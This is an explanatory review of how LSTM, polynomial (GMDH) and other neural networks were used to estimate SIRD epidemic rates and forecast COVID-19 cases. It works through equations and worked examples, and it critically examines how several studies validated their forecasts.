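# Estimating epidemic parameters with LSTMs and other neural networks, and where the forecasts fail

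## Epidemic models, reported cases and recurrent networks

Epidemiologists describe the spread of an infectious disease with a few rates: the number of people one infectious person infects per day, and the shares of infectious people who recover and die each day. Researchers can't observe these rates directly, so they estimate them from daily counts of cases, recoveries and deaths. They usually do this with a compartmental model, a set of equations describing how people move between states such as susceptible, infectious and recovered. Kermack and McKendrick published the classic version in 1927.

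During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups applied neural networks to case counts. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the output matches known examples. Some groups used these networks to estimate epidemic rates, others to forecast cases days or weeks ahead, and many did both in the same paper. In *Application of machine learning in the prediction of COVID-19 daily new cases*, Ghafouri-Fard, Mohammad-Rahimi and colleagues (2021) searched the literature up to June 2021 and found that long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, were among the most common choices.

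### The SIRD equations

The SIRD model sorts a population of N people into four groups: susceptible (S), infectious (I), recovered (R) and dead (D). Four equations give the rate at which each group changes:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − (γ + μ)I

dR/dt = γI

dD/dt = μI

The transmission rate β is the number of new infections one infectious person would cause per day if everyone else were susceptible. Only a share S/N of the people they meet is susceptible, so each infectious person causes βS/N new infections per day, and all I of them together cause βSI/N. The recovery rate γ is the fraction of infectious people who recover each day, and the death rate μ is the fraction who die. Whoever leaves one group enters another, so N (which includes the dead) stays constant. The equations leave out births and deaths from other causes, and they assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone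 else. Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, write that real populations frequently violate this assumption of even mixing.

Suppose a city of 1,000,000 people has 900,000 susceptible and 10,000 infectious, with β = 0.3, γ = 0.1 and μ = 0.002. In one day, 0.3 × 900,000 × 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 2,700 people become infected, 1,000 recover and 20 die. The infectious group therefore grows by 2,700 − 1,000 − 20 = 1,680, to 11,680.

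The reproduction number condenses this into one figure, the average number of people that one case infects. An infectious person leaves the group at a rate of γ + μ = 0.102 per day and so stays in it for about 9.8 days on average. In a fully susceptible population the result is the basic reproduction number, R0 = β/(γ + μ), here about 2.94. Under current conditions it is the effective reproduction number, which many authors write as Rt:

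Re = (βS/N)/(γ + μ)

In the example, Re is 0.27/0.102, or about 2.65. The infectious group grows when Re is above 1 and shrinks when Re is below 1. If the three rates never changed, Re would reach 1 when S fell to 340,000, because about two-thirds of contacts would be with people who could no longer catch the disease.

Among other compartmental models, SEIR has an exposed group for people who are infected but not yet infectious, SIR merges the dead into the recovered, and SIRS lets recovered people become susceptible again.

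### From counts to rates

The classic equations hold β constant, which was wrong for COVID-19. Lockdowns, masks and contact tracing cut the number of infectious contacts within weeks, and relaxing them raised it again. Modellers therefore write β(t), and often γ(t) and μ(t) as well, and estimate a value for each day or week. Long, Khaliq and Furati (2021), in *Identification and prediction of time-varying parameters of COVID-19 model*, compute R0 from the rates at the start of the outbreak and treat it as an upper bound on Re. That holds only as long as β/(γ + μ) stays at or below its starting value, and a more transmissible variant can push it higher.

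Health agencies publish counts, so the transmission rate β and the removal rate have to be estimated from those. The most direct way is to solve the model's equations for the rates, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2020) did with Chinese data in *A Time-dependent SIR model for COVID-19 with Undetectable Infected Persons*. They counted deaths among the recovered and assumed that nearly everyone is susceptible early in an outbreak, so that S/N is close to 1. The removal rate on a given day is then the number of new removals divided by the number infectious. The transmission rate is the sum of the increase in the number infectious and the new removals, divided by the number infectious.

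On the example city, the first formula gives 1,020/10,000 = 0.102, which is exactly γ + μ. The second gives (1,680 + 1,020)/10,000 = 0.27, when the true β is 0.3. This estimate is too low because the formula uses N in place of S, although a tenth of the city is no longer susceptible. Dividing by S/N = 0.9 corrects it, but nobody counts S directly either. A modeller calculates S by subtracting all past infections from N, and official counts include only some of those infections (the reporting fraction, ρ).

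Reported cases also lag transmission by days or weeks because of the incubation period, the time people take to get tested and the time laboratories take to report results. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, point out that an estimate of Rt from unadjusted counts trails the true value by roughly the average delay.

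The method of Cori and co-workers, which Gostic and colleagues recommend for near real-time use, estimates the reproduction number without compartments or separate values for β, γ and μ. It divides today's new infections by a weighted sum of earlier ones. The weights come from the generation interval, the time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. Work of this kind has multiplied since 2020, and researchers and public health staff met for three days in September 2024 to take stock of it. *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number* grew out of that meeting.

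### Training a neural network

Researchers estimated epidemic rates by curve fitting long before neural networks. In the least-squares method that Huang and Morris describe, a computer solves the SIR equations for many pairs of β and γ, compares each curve with the observed counts, and keeps the pair with the smallest sum of squared differences. Training a neural network also means adjusting numbers to fit the data, but there are far more of them.

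A neural network consists of layers of units, and the outputs of each layer are the inputs of the next. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a curved function such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps any number to between −1 and 1. Without the curved functions, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer that computes weighted sums.

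The loss function measures how far the output is from the data, and training changes the weights to reduce the loss. Suppose a model with one weight, w, predicts tomorrow's β as w times today's. If w starts at 1, today's β is 0.30 and tomorrow's turns out to be 0.27, the prediction is 0.30 and the squared error is 0.0009. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × 0.03 × 0.30 = 0.018. Lowering w by that amount, to 0.982, moves the prediction to 0.2946 and reduces the squared error to about 0.0006. Real training repeats such steps thousands of times for all weights at once. The backpropagation algorithm computes the slopes, and an optimiser, usually Adam in this literature, sets the size of each step.

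With enough weights, a network can reproduce its training data almost perfectly, including the noise. This is called overfitting, and the standard guard against it is to split the data. Modellers fit the weights on a training set, use a validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and compute the final score on a test set kept out of both steps. For epidemic data, the split has to be chronological. If the test days are scattered among the training days, the network only has to fill gaps between days it was trained on.

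The score is very often the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between observed and predicted values. If the true counts on three days are 100, 120 and 150 and the forecasts are 110, 115 and 130, the errors are −10, 5 and 20, and the RMSE is the square root of 175, about 13 cases. The mean absolute error is a little under 12. RMSE is higher because squaring gives the largest error more weight.

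RMSE is in the units of the data, so it can't be used alone to compare forecasts for places of different size. One hybrid method in the review by Ghafouri-Fard and colleagues had RMSEs between 55 and 632 across five countries, but we can't tell from those figures where it worked best. The reviewers concluded that they could not compare the studies they had collected because the models were trained on different data.

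### The LSTM cell

The simplest way to extend a series of past β values is a weighted sum. Chen and colleagues predicted each day's β as a constant plus fixed weights times the values of the preceding days, and found the weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. A recurrent neural network instead uses a state, a set of numbers that it keeps from day to day and updates with each new input, applying the same weights at every step.

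Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. For a network to learn that something sixty days ago matters now, backpropagation has to carry the error signal back through sixty updates, each of which multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, less than 0.2 percent of the signal remains after sixty updates. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in 1997 to address this vanishing gradient problem. At each step, the LSTM updates its central part, the cell state c, by multiplying it by a factor close to 1 and adding a new term. With a factor of 0.99, more than half the signal remains after sixty steps.

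At each step t, the LSTM cell takes in the new input xₜ (say, today's count or today's β) and its own previous output hₜ₋₁. Three gates regulate the cell state. Each gate is a small layer that uses the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to produce multipliers between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights W and U and the biases b.

The forget gate gives the share of the old cell state to keep:

fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)

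The input gate gives the share of new material to let in:

iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)

The new material itself is a candidate value between −1 and 1:

c̃ₜ = tanh(W_c xₜ + U_c hₜ₋₁ + b_c)

The cell state is then the retained part of the old plus the admitted part of the new, with ⊙ for multiplication element by element:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ

Last, the output gate controls how much of the cell state shows in the output:

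oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

If a single-unit cell has an old state of 0.8, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.2 and a candidate of 0.5, its new state is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. With the output gate at 0.5, the output is 0.5 × tanh(0.82), or about 0.34. A final layer turns the outputs into a forecast. Because the cell works with numbers of this size, researchers rescale case counts or rates before training and then convert the results back.

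The original LSTM had no forget gate, so a cell could not reset itself. Schmidhuber, Felix Gers and others later added one, and then "peephole" connections that feed the cell state into the gates. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, tested the standard version against eight variants in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant did significantly better, and removing the forget gate or the output tanh hurt performance most. According to *Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM)*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, LSTMs were the leading sequence models from 2011 until 2017, when Transformers, which have no recurrent step, began to displace them.

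That record comes from much larger datasets. The speech set that Greff and colleagues used has 3,696 training sequences of about 304 frames each, more than a million frames in all. Long and colleagues trained an LSTM with three layers of 80 units on weekly values of β, γ and μ for New York, New Mexico and Texas over six months of 2020, or 26 weeks. By the equations above, such a network has about 130,000 weights and biases. It can match 26 values of a rate exactly and still predict the 27th badly, so only its performance on later weeks shows whether it can forecast.

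### Fitting, estimating and forecasting

Papers in this field tend not to distinguish between three tasks that need different evidence. Fitting means finding a curve close to past counts. Estimating means finding the value of a parameter such as β. Forecasting means predicting counts before anyone has seen them.

Long and colleagues trained one network to fit the reported counts and to return β, γ and μ, then put those rates back into the SIRD equations and solved them. The solution stayed reasonably close to the reported data, so they concluded that the rates were right. But a close fit doesn't establish this, because other rates might reproduce the same counts equally well (the problem of identifiability). Some of their results also look doubtful. In Texas, the early values of Re were too large, as they acknowledge, and later ones swung between 0 and 4. In New York, where the data contained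 few recoveries relative to infections, Re stayed above 1 for the full six months. When recoveries go unrecorded, people are still counted as infectious long after they have stopped infecting anyone. For the forecast, the LSTM extended the weekly rates by four weeks and the SIRD equations converted them into cases. The forecast was close in New York and roughly right in New Mexico, but in Texas it missed a sharp rise and fall at the end of September.

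Testing an estimate properly requires knowing the true value, which in practice means simulating an epidemic. Gostic and colleagues simulated outbreaks using an SEIR model in which the reproduction number fell from 2.0 to 0.8 and then rose to 1.15, and ran three estimation methods on the results. Cori's method tracked the changes accurately. A method based on the SIR equations, which have no exposed stage, gave values that were too low whenever the true number was well above 1, even though the simulated counts were complete and free of noise.

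Testing a forecast requires data from after the training period. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* distinguishes in-sample from out-of-sample performance, and measures the latter on a hold-out period using only information from the fitting period. Teaching slides from DHIS2, a health-information platform, extend this with a rolling origin, which means training the model up to one date, forecasting, moving the date forward, repeating, and averaging the errors.

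A method that succeeds at one of these tasks may fail at another, as the example city shows. The shortcut formula put β at 0.27, which is 10% too low. Yet a forecast from that value gives 3,154 new infections for the following day, close to the 3,144 from the full equations, because the errors in β and S nearly cancel. A correct β can also lead to a wrong forecast. If a modeller has the correct β of 0.3, but the city closes its schools and offices the next morning and β drops to 0.15, new infections that day come to 1,572, half of what the correct estimate implied.

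## Polynomial neural networks fitted to the first weeks of COVID-19

In early February 2020, researchers had only about two weeks of daily counts from China, compared with the six months of data Long and colleagues had for their LSTM. Fong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Finding an Accurate Early Forecasting Model from Small Dataset*, chose a polynomial neural network (PNN) for those data because a PNN starts small and adds units only as long as they reduce its error.

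### The group method of data handling

PNNs come from the group method of data handling (GMDH), which Alexey Ivakhnenko developed at the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv in 1968. The method builds up a general formula known as the Kolmogorov-Gabor polynomial. For inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, it is:

y = a₀ + Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ aᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

A polynomial with enough terms can approximate almost any smooth relationship, but the number of coefficients grows quickly with its degree. With five inputs, a quadratic polynomial has 21 coefficients and a cubic has 56. If there are more coefficients than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Ivakhnenko (1971), in *Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems*, dismissed all of them as too sensitive to small changes in the data.

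When a polynomial has as many coefficients as there are data points, it can fit the data exactly, but a small change in the data can change its forecast a lot. A quadratic in time has three coefficients, so it passes exactly through counts of 200, 250 and 320 on days one to three, and it forecasts 520 for day five. If the second count had been 260, the fit would still be exact, but that increase of 10 would lower the day-five forecast by 80, to 440.

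Ivakhnenko's solution was never to fit the whole polynomial at once. Each unit, or neuron, has only two inputs and six coefficients:

z = a₀ + a₁xᵢ + a₂xⱼ + a₃xᵢxⱼ + a₄xᵢ² + a₅xⱼ²

The network then grows as follows:

1. Divide the data into a training set and a testing set.
2. Build a neuron for every pair of inputs, and find its six coefficients by least squares on the training set.
3. Measure each neuron's error on the testing set, keep the best neurons and discard the rest.
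4. Use the outputs of the surviving neurons as the inputs of the next layer and repeat. A quadratic of quadratics has degree four, so each layer doubles the degree.
5. Stop when the lowest error on the testing set no longer falls.

Ivakhnenko compared this to plant breeding, where growers sow many seeds, keep the best of the harvest and cross those again, but the plants degenerate after too many generations.

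The testing set is there to prevent overfitting. Extra layers nearly always lower the training error, so that error alone would rarely give a reason to stop adding them. A neuron that has fitted noise tends to do badly on points not used to set its coefficients, and step 3 removes it. But because the method uses the testing set at every layer, the set is in effect a validation set, and the lowest error on it is too optimistic to serve as a forecast score.

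Ivakhnenko's own example, a model of the British economy, also used very little data. He had 15 years of figures, which gave 13 usable points, 10 for training and 3 for testing. Each layer had 91 candidate neurons, one for each pair of the 14 inputs. The error reached its minimum of 2.71% in the sixth layer, where the polynomial had degree 64. Three test points are a weak filter for that many candidates. If all 91 neurons picked "high" or "low" at random for each of the three values, about 11 would get all three right. For 1969, a year outside both sets, the model predicted 0.6978 for one economic index, and the true value was 0.691. Ivakhnenko's earlier cubic trend gave 0.6857, which was slightly closer.

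### Fourteen days of suspected cases

Fong and colleagues submitted their paper on 5 February 2020, and the journal published it two days later. They used 14 daily values, from 21 January to 3 February, to forecast the number of new suspected cases (people with symptoms but no diagnosis yet) in China for the next six days. They also had daily figures for confirmed, critical, cured and dead patients, which they could use as additional inputs.

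They ran classical time-series methods, machine-learning models and PNNs on the same 14 values and chose the one with the lowest RMSE. They tried two types of PNN. The combinatorial type (Combi) tests combinations of terms in a single polynomial and gradually raises the powers, while the multilayer iterative type (MIA) grows layers of two-input neurons. Each type also had a version with corrective feedback (PNN+cf), which adds two inputs, the previous value of the series and the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted values in earlier rounds of training). The residuals are meant to let the network compensate for its own systematic errors.

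| RMSE by input series | Combi | Combi with feedback | MIA | MIA with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 200.0 | 174.4 | 153.7 | 151.8 |
| Suspected, confirmed | 190.6 | 189.7 | 155.7 | 154.1 |
| Suspected, confirmed, critical | 190.6 | 160.3 | 138.0 | 136.5 |
| Suspected, critical | 193.5 | 167.5 | 158.2 | 162.2 |
| Suspected, cured | 276.9 | 241.1 | 183.9 | 190.0 |
| Suspected, died | 290.1 | 223.0 | 186.2 | 186.2 |

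The MIA network with feedback and three input series had the lowest RMSE, 136.5, and a decision tree had the highest, 1,744.5. Feedback improved the best result only slightly, since the same network without it had an RMSE of 138.0. Across the eight input combinations that Fong and colleagues tried, feedback always lowered the error of the Combi networks, but it lowered the error of the MIA networks in only four cases, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one.

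The winning network forecast that the trend would dip and the epidemic subside. Fong and colleagues added that new data would very likely change the forecast, perhaps completely. The classical methods disagreed about the trend after the first 14 days. ARIMA (which predicts from past values and past errors) forecast a decline, exponential smoothing gave a flat line, and the two Holt-Winters versions, which extend a trend, forecast growth. Holt-Winters had the lowest RMSE of the classical methods, so applying the same selection rule to them alone would have produced a forecast of steady growth.

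### What the low error measured

Fong and colleagues selected their model by RMSE, which they describe as a curve-fitting error. It measures how closely each model matched the 14 days it was trained on. They argue that a PNN is unlikely to overfit because it grows step by step from a simple structure, but in Ivakhnenko's method that protection depends on held-out data, and they describe no split of the 14 values. The software may have made one internally, since the networks with all five series did worse than those with three. With plain least squares, extra inputs can't increase the training error, because the fit can set their coefficients to zero. Even if there was a split, the final choice was the best of 32 networks on the same two weeks.

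The winning network has five inputs, made up of three series, one lagged value and one residual. A full quadratic in five inputs has 21 coefficients, more than the 14 observations available. A PNN estimates six coefficients per neuron instead of all 21 together, which is the best argument for using one on a short series. However, the search still fits many neurons to the same few days, and some will fit well by luck.

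Fitting was also easier than forecasting. During training, the network predicted one day ahead, and the next residual was then calculated from the true value. For 4 to 9 February, there were no true values from which to calculate new residuals, and the counts of confirmed and critical patients were also missing. Fong and colleagues don't explain how they filled these gaps.

### The official counts for 4 to 9 February

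China's National Health Commission published the numbers needed to check the forecast in its 2020 briefings *Feb 4*, *Feb 5*, *Feb 6*, *Feb 7*, *Feb 8*, *Feb 9* and *Feb 10*, each covering the day before.

| Day | New suspected cases | New confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February (last training day) | 5,072 | 3,235 |
| 4 February | 3,971 | 3,887 |
| 5 February | 5,328 | 3,694 |
| 6 February | 4,833 | 3,143 |
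| 7 February | 4,214 | 3,399 |
| 8 February | 3,916 | 2,656 |
| 9 February | 4,008 | 3,062 |

The forecast correctly predicted that new suspected cases would fall. They averaged 4,378 a day over the six days, 14% below the count for 3 February, and ended 21% below it. But the decline had already begun in the training data, as the count for 2 February was 5,173, according to The Star's *New suspected coronavirus cases in China drops for second consecutive day* (2020). The daily counts also varied much more than an RMSE of 136.5 would suggest. Between 4 and 5 February they rose by 1,357, about ten times the RMSE.

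Fong and colleagues show their six forecast values only as a curve, so the forecast's exact error isn't available. For scale, a naive baseline that repeats the last known value of 5,072 for all six days has an RMSE of about 870.

The second half of the forecast, that the epidemic would subside, did not come true in those six days. New confirmed cases averaged 3,307 a day, slightly more than on 3 February. The number of suspected cases can fall for reasons other than fewer infections, such as changes in how doctors classify patients. On 12 February, a change in Hubei's case definition added 13,332 clinically diagnosed cases to the confirmed count, according to the briefing reprinted in Global & Disaster Medicine's *China* (2020).

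The PNN could not distinguish between these explanations because it has no susceptible or infectious group and its coefficients have no epidemiological meaning. It forecasts a series of counts and does not estimate β, γ or a reproduction number.

### An earlier attempt to estimate the rate of spread

Ten years earlier, Rao and Kumar (2010), in *Estimation of Parameters of an Infectious Disease Model using Neural Networks*, had used a neural network for a quantity in an epidemic model. Their model resembles SIR with vaccination, and in it the rate of spread, the number of new infections per unit of time, is:

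rate = β × S^m₁ × I^m₂

The exponents m₁ and m₂ let infections grow less than proportionally with the size of each group. When both are 1, the rate is βSI, as in the SIRD equations, except that β includes the factor 1/N.

Rao and Kumar simulated an epidemic by solving the equations on a computer. They then trained small networks, each with one input, five hidden units and one output, to predict the number of susceptible people from the number infectious. They used the formula above to turn that prediction into a rate of spread. In their charts, the networks' rates were closer to the true ones than those from linear and quadratic regression.

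Although the title refers to parameters, Rao and Kumar set β, m₁ and m₂ themselves and used the networks only to estimate the number of susceptible people, S. The test was also easy because the data were noise-free and the test points came from the same simulated epidemic as the training points. Before training, they sorted the data into three clusters by the numbers of susceptible and infectious people and trained a network for each. Choosing the right network for a test point therefore required S, which the network was supposed to estimate.

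### Tests on later days

Other groups soon compared polynomials and neural networks on days outside the training data. In *Predictive Analysis of COVID-19 Time-series Data from Johns Hopkins University*, Javid, Liang and colleagues (2020) forecast cumulative cases in 12 countries with two methods. One was a cubic polynomial fitted to the most recent days. The other was an extreme learning machine, a network with one hidden layer and random input weights, in which only the output weights are trained. They chose it to limit overfitting on short series. The network was generally more accurate than the cubic, especially further ahead and when they updated its settings every day.

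The forecast errors depended heavily on the horizon. With data up to 20 May 2020, the average error over the last ten days was at most 0.5% one day ahead in all 12 countries. Fourteen days ahead, it was 0.8% in Italy, 19.4% in France and 33.9% in India. Errors look small as percentages of a cumulative total because most of the total is already known when the forecast is made. On 4 May, Javid and colleagues forecast 26,184 cases in Sweden by 11 May, and the reported number was 26,670. The shortfall of 486 is 1.8% of the total, but 14% of the 3,454 cases that Sweden added between 5 and 11 May.

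*Curse of Small Sample Size in Forecasting of the Active Cases* (2020) compared how well linear regression, a standard feed-forward network and an LSTM forecast the number of active cases. None could make accurate long-term forecasts from so few samples, even with fewer inputs to keep the models simple.

Several later COVID-19 studies also used GMDH. In *Investigation of hybrid neo-fuzzy neural networks in the problem of pandemic forecasting*, Zaychenko, Zaichenko and Hamidov (2021) used it to build the structure of a network that combines neural and fuzzy-logic methods for short-term forecasts. In *From data to action*, Charles, Mousavi and colleagues (2023) used GMDH and two other methods, with data up to January 2022, to forecast cases, recoveries and deaths in Iran and the United Kingdom six months ahead. Six months is about thirteen times the horizon at which the errors of Javid and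 colleagues had reached a third in India.

The most demanding test was in Chile, where Goic, Bozanic-Leal and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19*, forecast how many intensive-care beds each region would need. They sent real-time forecasts to the health authorities every few days from May 2020. On 11 June they added a GMDH network, which used only past values of the bed series, to a set of autoregressive models, other neural networks and a compartmental model of patients moving through intensive care. For each report they discarded the two most extreme forecasts and averaged the remaining four, always keeping the compartmental model because doctors found it easy to interpret.

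The combined forecast had an average error of 4% one week ahead and 9% two weeks ahead, but it did not always include GMDH. For example, the forecast for the Santiago region on 24 July averaged two other neural networks, an autoregressive-type model and the compartmental model. Bed numbers are also easier to forecast than new infections, because many of the patients who will need a bed next week have already tested positive or are already in intensive care.

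## LSTM networks that forecast case counts and transmission rates

Because there was little early COVID-19 data, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2020) trained the LSTM in *Modified SEIR and AI prediction of the epidemics trend of COVID-19* on data from the 2003 SARS outbreak. As COVID-19 case counts accumulated, other groups trained LSTMs on them. Some then used LSTMs to forecast the transmission rate β and the death rate μ, and calculated cases from those rates with the SIRD equations.

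### Networks trained on counts

Yang and colleagues converted China's cumulative SARS cases from April to June 2003 to new cases per day, then adjusted the data with an SEIR model to reflect COVID-19's estimated transmission, incubation and recovery. Their network had one LSTM layer of 25 units and an output layer, with about 2,700 weights in total. It predicted each day's new cases from those of the previous three days. After 500 rounds of training, they entered the COVID-19 counts for 22 January to 7 February 2020 and ran the network forward for 80 days.

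The LSTM forecast a peak of 3,886 new cases on 4 February and a total of 95,811 cases by the end of April. Yang and colleagues reported a "remarkable fit" with the actual new cases between 22 January and 10 February. However, the input included the first 17 of those 20 days, so only the last three tested the forecast. The input therefore already contained the peak, which the National Health Commission had put at 3,887 new cases.

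The LSTM's long-range forecast did fairly well. *Deep learning via LSTM models for COVID-19 infection forecasting in India* (Chandra, Jain and Chauhan, 2022) puts China's actual peak in early February and the end of the spread in mid-March. The LSTM's forecast of total cases was about 15% above the official total at the end of April, which was just under 83,000. The SEIR model that Yang and colleagues ran alongside the LSTM did worse. It forecast 122,122 cases, and even the lower end of its 95% interval, 89,741, was above the official total.

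The LSTM succeeded in large part because it was trained on SARS data. Those data contained a single wave, which ended within months under strict controls, and China's controls ended the first COVID-19 wave similarly. The network had no input for contacts or policy, so it would have forecast the same decline even if the controls had failed after 7 February. Yang and colleagues considered three months of SARS data a limited basis for longer-term prediction.

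Chimmula and Zhang (2020), in *Time Series Forecasting of COVID-19 transmission in Canada Using LSTM Networks*, trained an LSTM network on Canadian case counts up to 31 March 2020. They smoothed the data with a wavelet transform, added recoveries as an input, and used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. The RMSE was 34.83 cases for short-term predictions and 45.70 for long-term ones. A second network, trained on Italian data and applied to Canada, had a short-term RMSE of 51.46. From these models they forecast that Canada would peak within two weeks and that the outbreak would end within three months, around June, with small clusters possible until December.

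Canada's daily cases peaked on 2 May, according to Chandra and colleagues, about two and a half weeks later than forecast. A systematic review, *Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Regression Methods in the Problem of COVID-19 Spread*, judged the forecast June end date accurate for the first wave, but the outbreak did not end then. By 17 August Canada had 122,392 confirmed cases, and according to *Model-based forecasting for Canadian COVID-19 data*, the pandemic seemed unlikely to end soon.

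The test could not have revealed this. If the series began on 22 January, the first day of the Johns Hopkins data, the fifth used for testing covers two weeks. Canada's cases rose throughout the series, so the network had no Canadian peak or decline to learn from. A low error over two weeks of growth is therefore weak evidence that the network can predict when growth will stop.

Other groups found LSTMs unsuitable for such short series. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2020) report in *A Recurrent Neural Network and Differential Equation Based Spatiotemporal Infectious Disease Model* that LSTM models built for influenza, crime and traffic data performed poorly when applied directly to COVID-19.

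### Forecasts fed back as input

Yang and colleagues' network produces one day at a time, so a longer forecast has to use earlier forecasts as inputs. For 8 February, all three inputs are real counts. For 9 February, one of them is the network's own forecast, and from 11 February onwards all three are:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ₋₂, xₜ₋₁, xₜ)

x̂ₜ₊₂ = F(xₜ₋₁, xₜ, x̂ₜ₊₁)

In the recursive strategy, the network uses each forecast as input to the next, so any error in the first forecast carries into the second. *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that the error of recursive forecasts grows with the number of steps, compared with a run in which the network receives the true value each time.

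*The Granularity Paradox* (2026) works through the simplest case, a series in which each value is φ times the previous one plus noise. The forecast h steps ahead is φʰ times today's value. If the estimate of φ is off by δ, the error from that alone is:

[(φ + δ)ʰ − φʰ] × today's value

Suppose a city has a steady 1,000 new cases a day, so that φ is 1, and a model estimates φ as 1.02. The forecast for tomorrow is 1,020, which is 2% too high. The forecast is 15% too high after one week, 32% after two weeks and 81% after 30 days, and after 60 days it is more than three times the true number. If the true and estimated φ are both below 1, the same mistake causes a smaller absolute error, because both curves approach zero.

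Errors also build up when a network forecasts daily changes and a modeller adds them up, as Yang and colleagues did to get their total for the end of April. *Leaky-integrator reconstruction* (2026) measured this on sixteen datasets with six kinds of network, including the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is similar to the LSTM but has fewer gates and a single state. After 336 steps, the error was 14 times the first-step error when forecasts were built from summed changes, and 5 times when the networks forecast the level of the series directly. The type of network hardly affected how fast the error grew.

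Random errors partly cancel when added up, so their sum grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of steps. But if a network's forecasts are slightly too high every day, its errors don't cancel. In the same experiments, the trained networks' errors at 336 steps were at least twice what purely random errors would have produced.

The alternative to recursive forecasting is to train a network to output several days at once. Chandra and colleagues' LSTMs took six past values and returned the next four days. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and Abdallah, 2025) shows that, with nonlinear models such as neural networks, recursive forecasts can have lower bias (systematic error) and higher variance (sensitivity to the particular training data) than direct forecasts, the reverse of textbook advice. This can happen because applying a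 nonlinear function repeatedly can represent more complex patterns than applying it once. The variance of a recursive forecast equals the one-step variance multiplied by an amplification factor.

Chandra and colleagues wanted to forecast further than four days ahead, so they returned to recursion, feeding the forecasts back in for 60 days. They predicted a steady decline in India through October and November 2021. The 95% bands around the forecast come from 30 training runs with different starting weights, and show how much the runs differ. They do not account for the chance that a new variant or a change in behaviour alters transmission, although Chandra and colleagues do warn about new variants.

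### Forecasting the rates instead of the counts

Case counts can grow tenfold in a month, while the transmission rate β stays within a much narrower range. In the two-step method, a modeller first estimates the rates for each day or week, then trains a network to forecast them. In 2020, Chen and colleagues used a weighted sum of past values for the second step. Long and colleagues later used an LSTM, with rates estimated by a network constrained by the SIRD equations, a type of model described in the next section.

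Bousquet, Conrad and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning forecasting using time-varying parameters of the SIRD model for Covid-19*, fitted the rates without a neural network. They argue that an LSTM trained directly on the four SIRD groups has to predict twice as many variables, may break the rules of the epidemic model, and gives no reproduction number. They applied their method to a year of data from France, the United Kingdom, Germany and South Korea:

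1. Hold the recovery rate γ at 1/14 per day, and find the β and μ that best carry the reported S, I, R and D from one day to the next under the SIRD equations.
2. Train an LSTM on eight daily inputs: S, I, R, D, β, μ, a mobility index from Google's phone-location reports, and the share of COVID-19 tests that were positive. Its outputs are the next day's β and μ.
3. Put the forecast β and μ into the SIRD equations and solve them numerically for the next S, I, R and D.

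Step 1 uses the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm, a standard method for least-squares fitting. It starts from a guess for β and μ and calculates how the predicted counts would change if either value changed slightly. It then takes the step that would minimise the squared error if changes in the counts were exactly proportional to changes in β and μ. If that step increases the error, the algorithm tries a shorter one.

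Because γ is fixed at 1/14, any difference between that value and the recovery rate in the reported data distorts the estimates of β and μ. In the example city from the first section, 2,700 people became infected, 1,000 recovered and 20 died in one day, and the true rates were β = 0.3, γ = 0.1 and μ = 0.002. The fixed γ gives only 714 recoveries. Least squares, with equal weight on the four groups, spreads the shortfall over the other terms and gives β = 0.289 and μ = 0.0115. β is only slightly off, but the death rate is almost six times its true value. Bousquet and colleagues calculate R0 as β/γ, which gives 4.05 here instead of the true 2.94.

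They measured accuracy on 14 test days per country. The figures below are relative errors, the size of the error divided by the size of the value they treated as true.

| Country | β | μ | S | I | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.32% | 10.2% | 0.0094% | 4.2% | 0.63% | 6.3% |
| United Kingdom | 0.31% | 9.3% | 0.017% | 3.8% | 0.18% | 2.2% |
| Germany | 0.31% | 9.7% | 0.0054% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 13% |
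| South Korea | 6.3% | 17.3% | 0.00008% | 0.94% | 0.20% | 3.4% |

The errors for S are tiny because almost everyone was still susceptible, so a model could get S nearly right without forecasting anything. South Korea has the largest error in β and the smallest in I, which suggests that the number infectious depends little on β over a short horizon. France shows the reverse pattern. Its 0.32% error in a β of about 0.1 would change I by only about 0.03% a day, yet I is off by 4.2%, so the network's β can't be the main cause. The fixed recovery rate is a more likely one.

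### What the test days measured

Bousquet and colleagues treat the β from the Levenberg-Marquardt fit as the true value. An error of 0.3% therefore means that the LSTM closely reproduced the fit, but it doesn't show that the fit found the real transmission rate. In the example city, a network with no error would return the fitted death rate of 0.0115.

Bousquet and colleagues also drew the 14 test days at random from the 365. On average, 13 of the 14 then have both the day before and the day after in the training set, so the network was mostly filling gaps. This is called data leakage, which means that information from the test set influences training and makes the score too good. They also do not report the error of a forecast that simply repeats the previous day's β, which would make the network's errors in β more informative.

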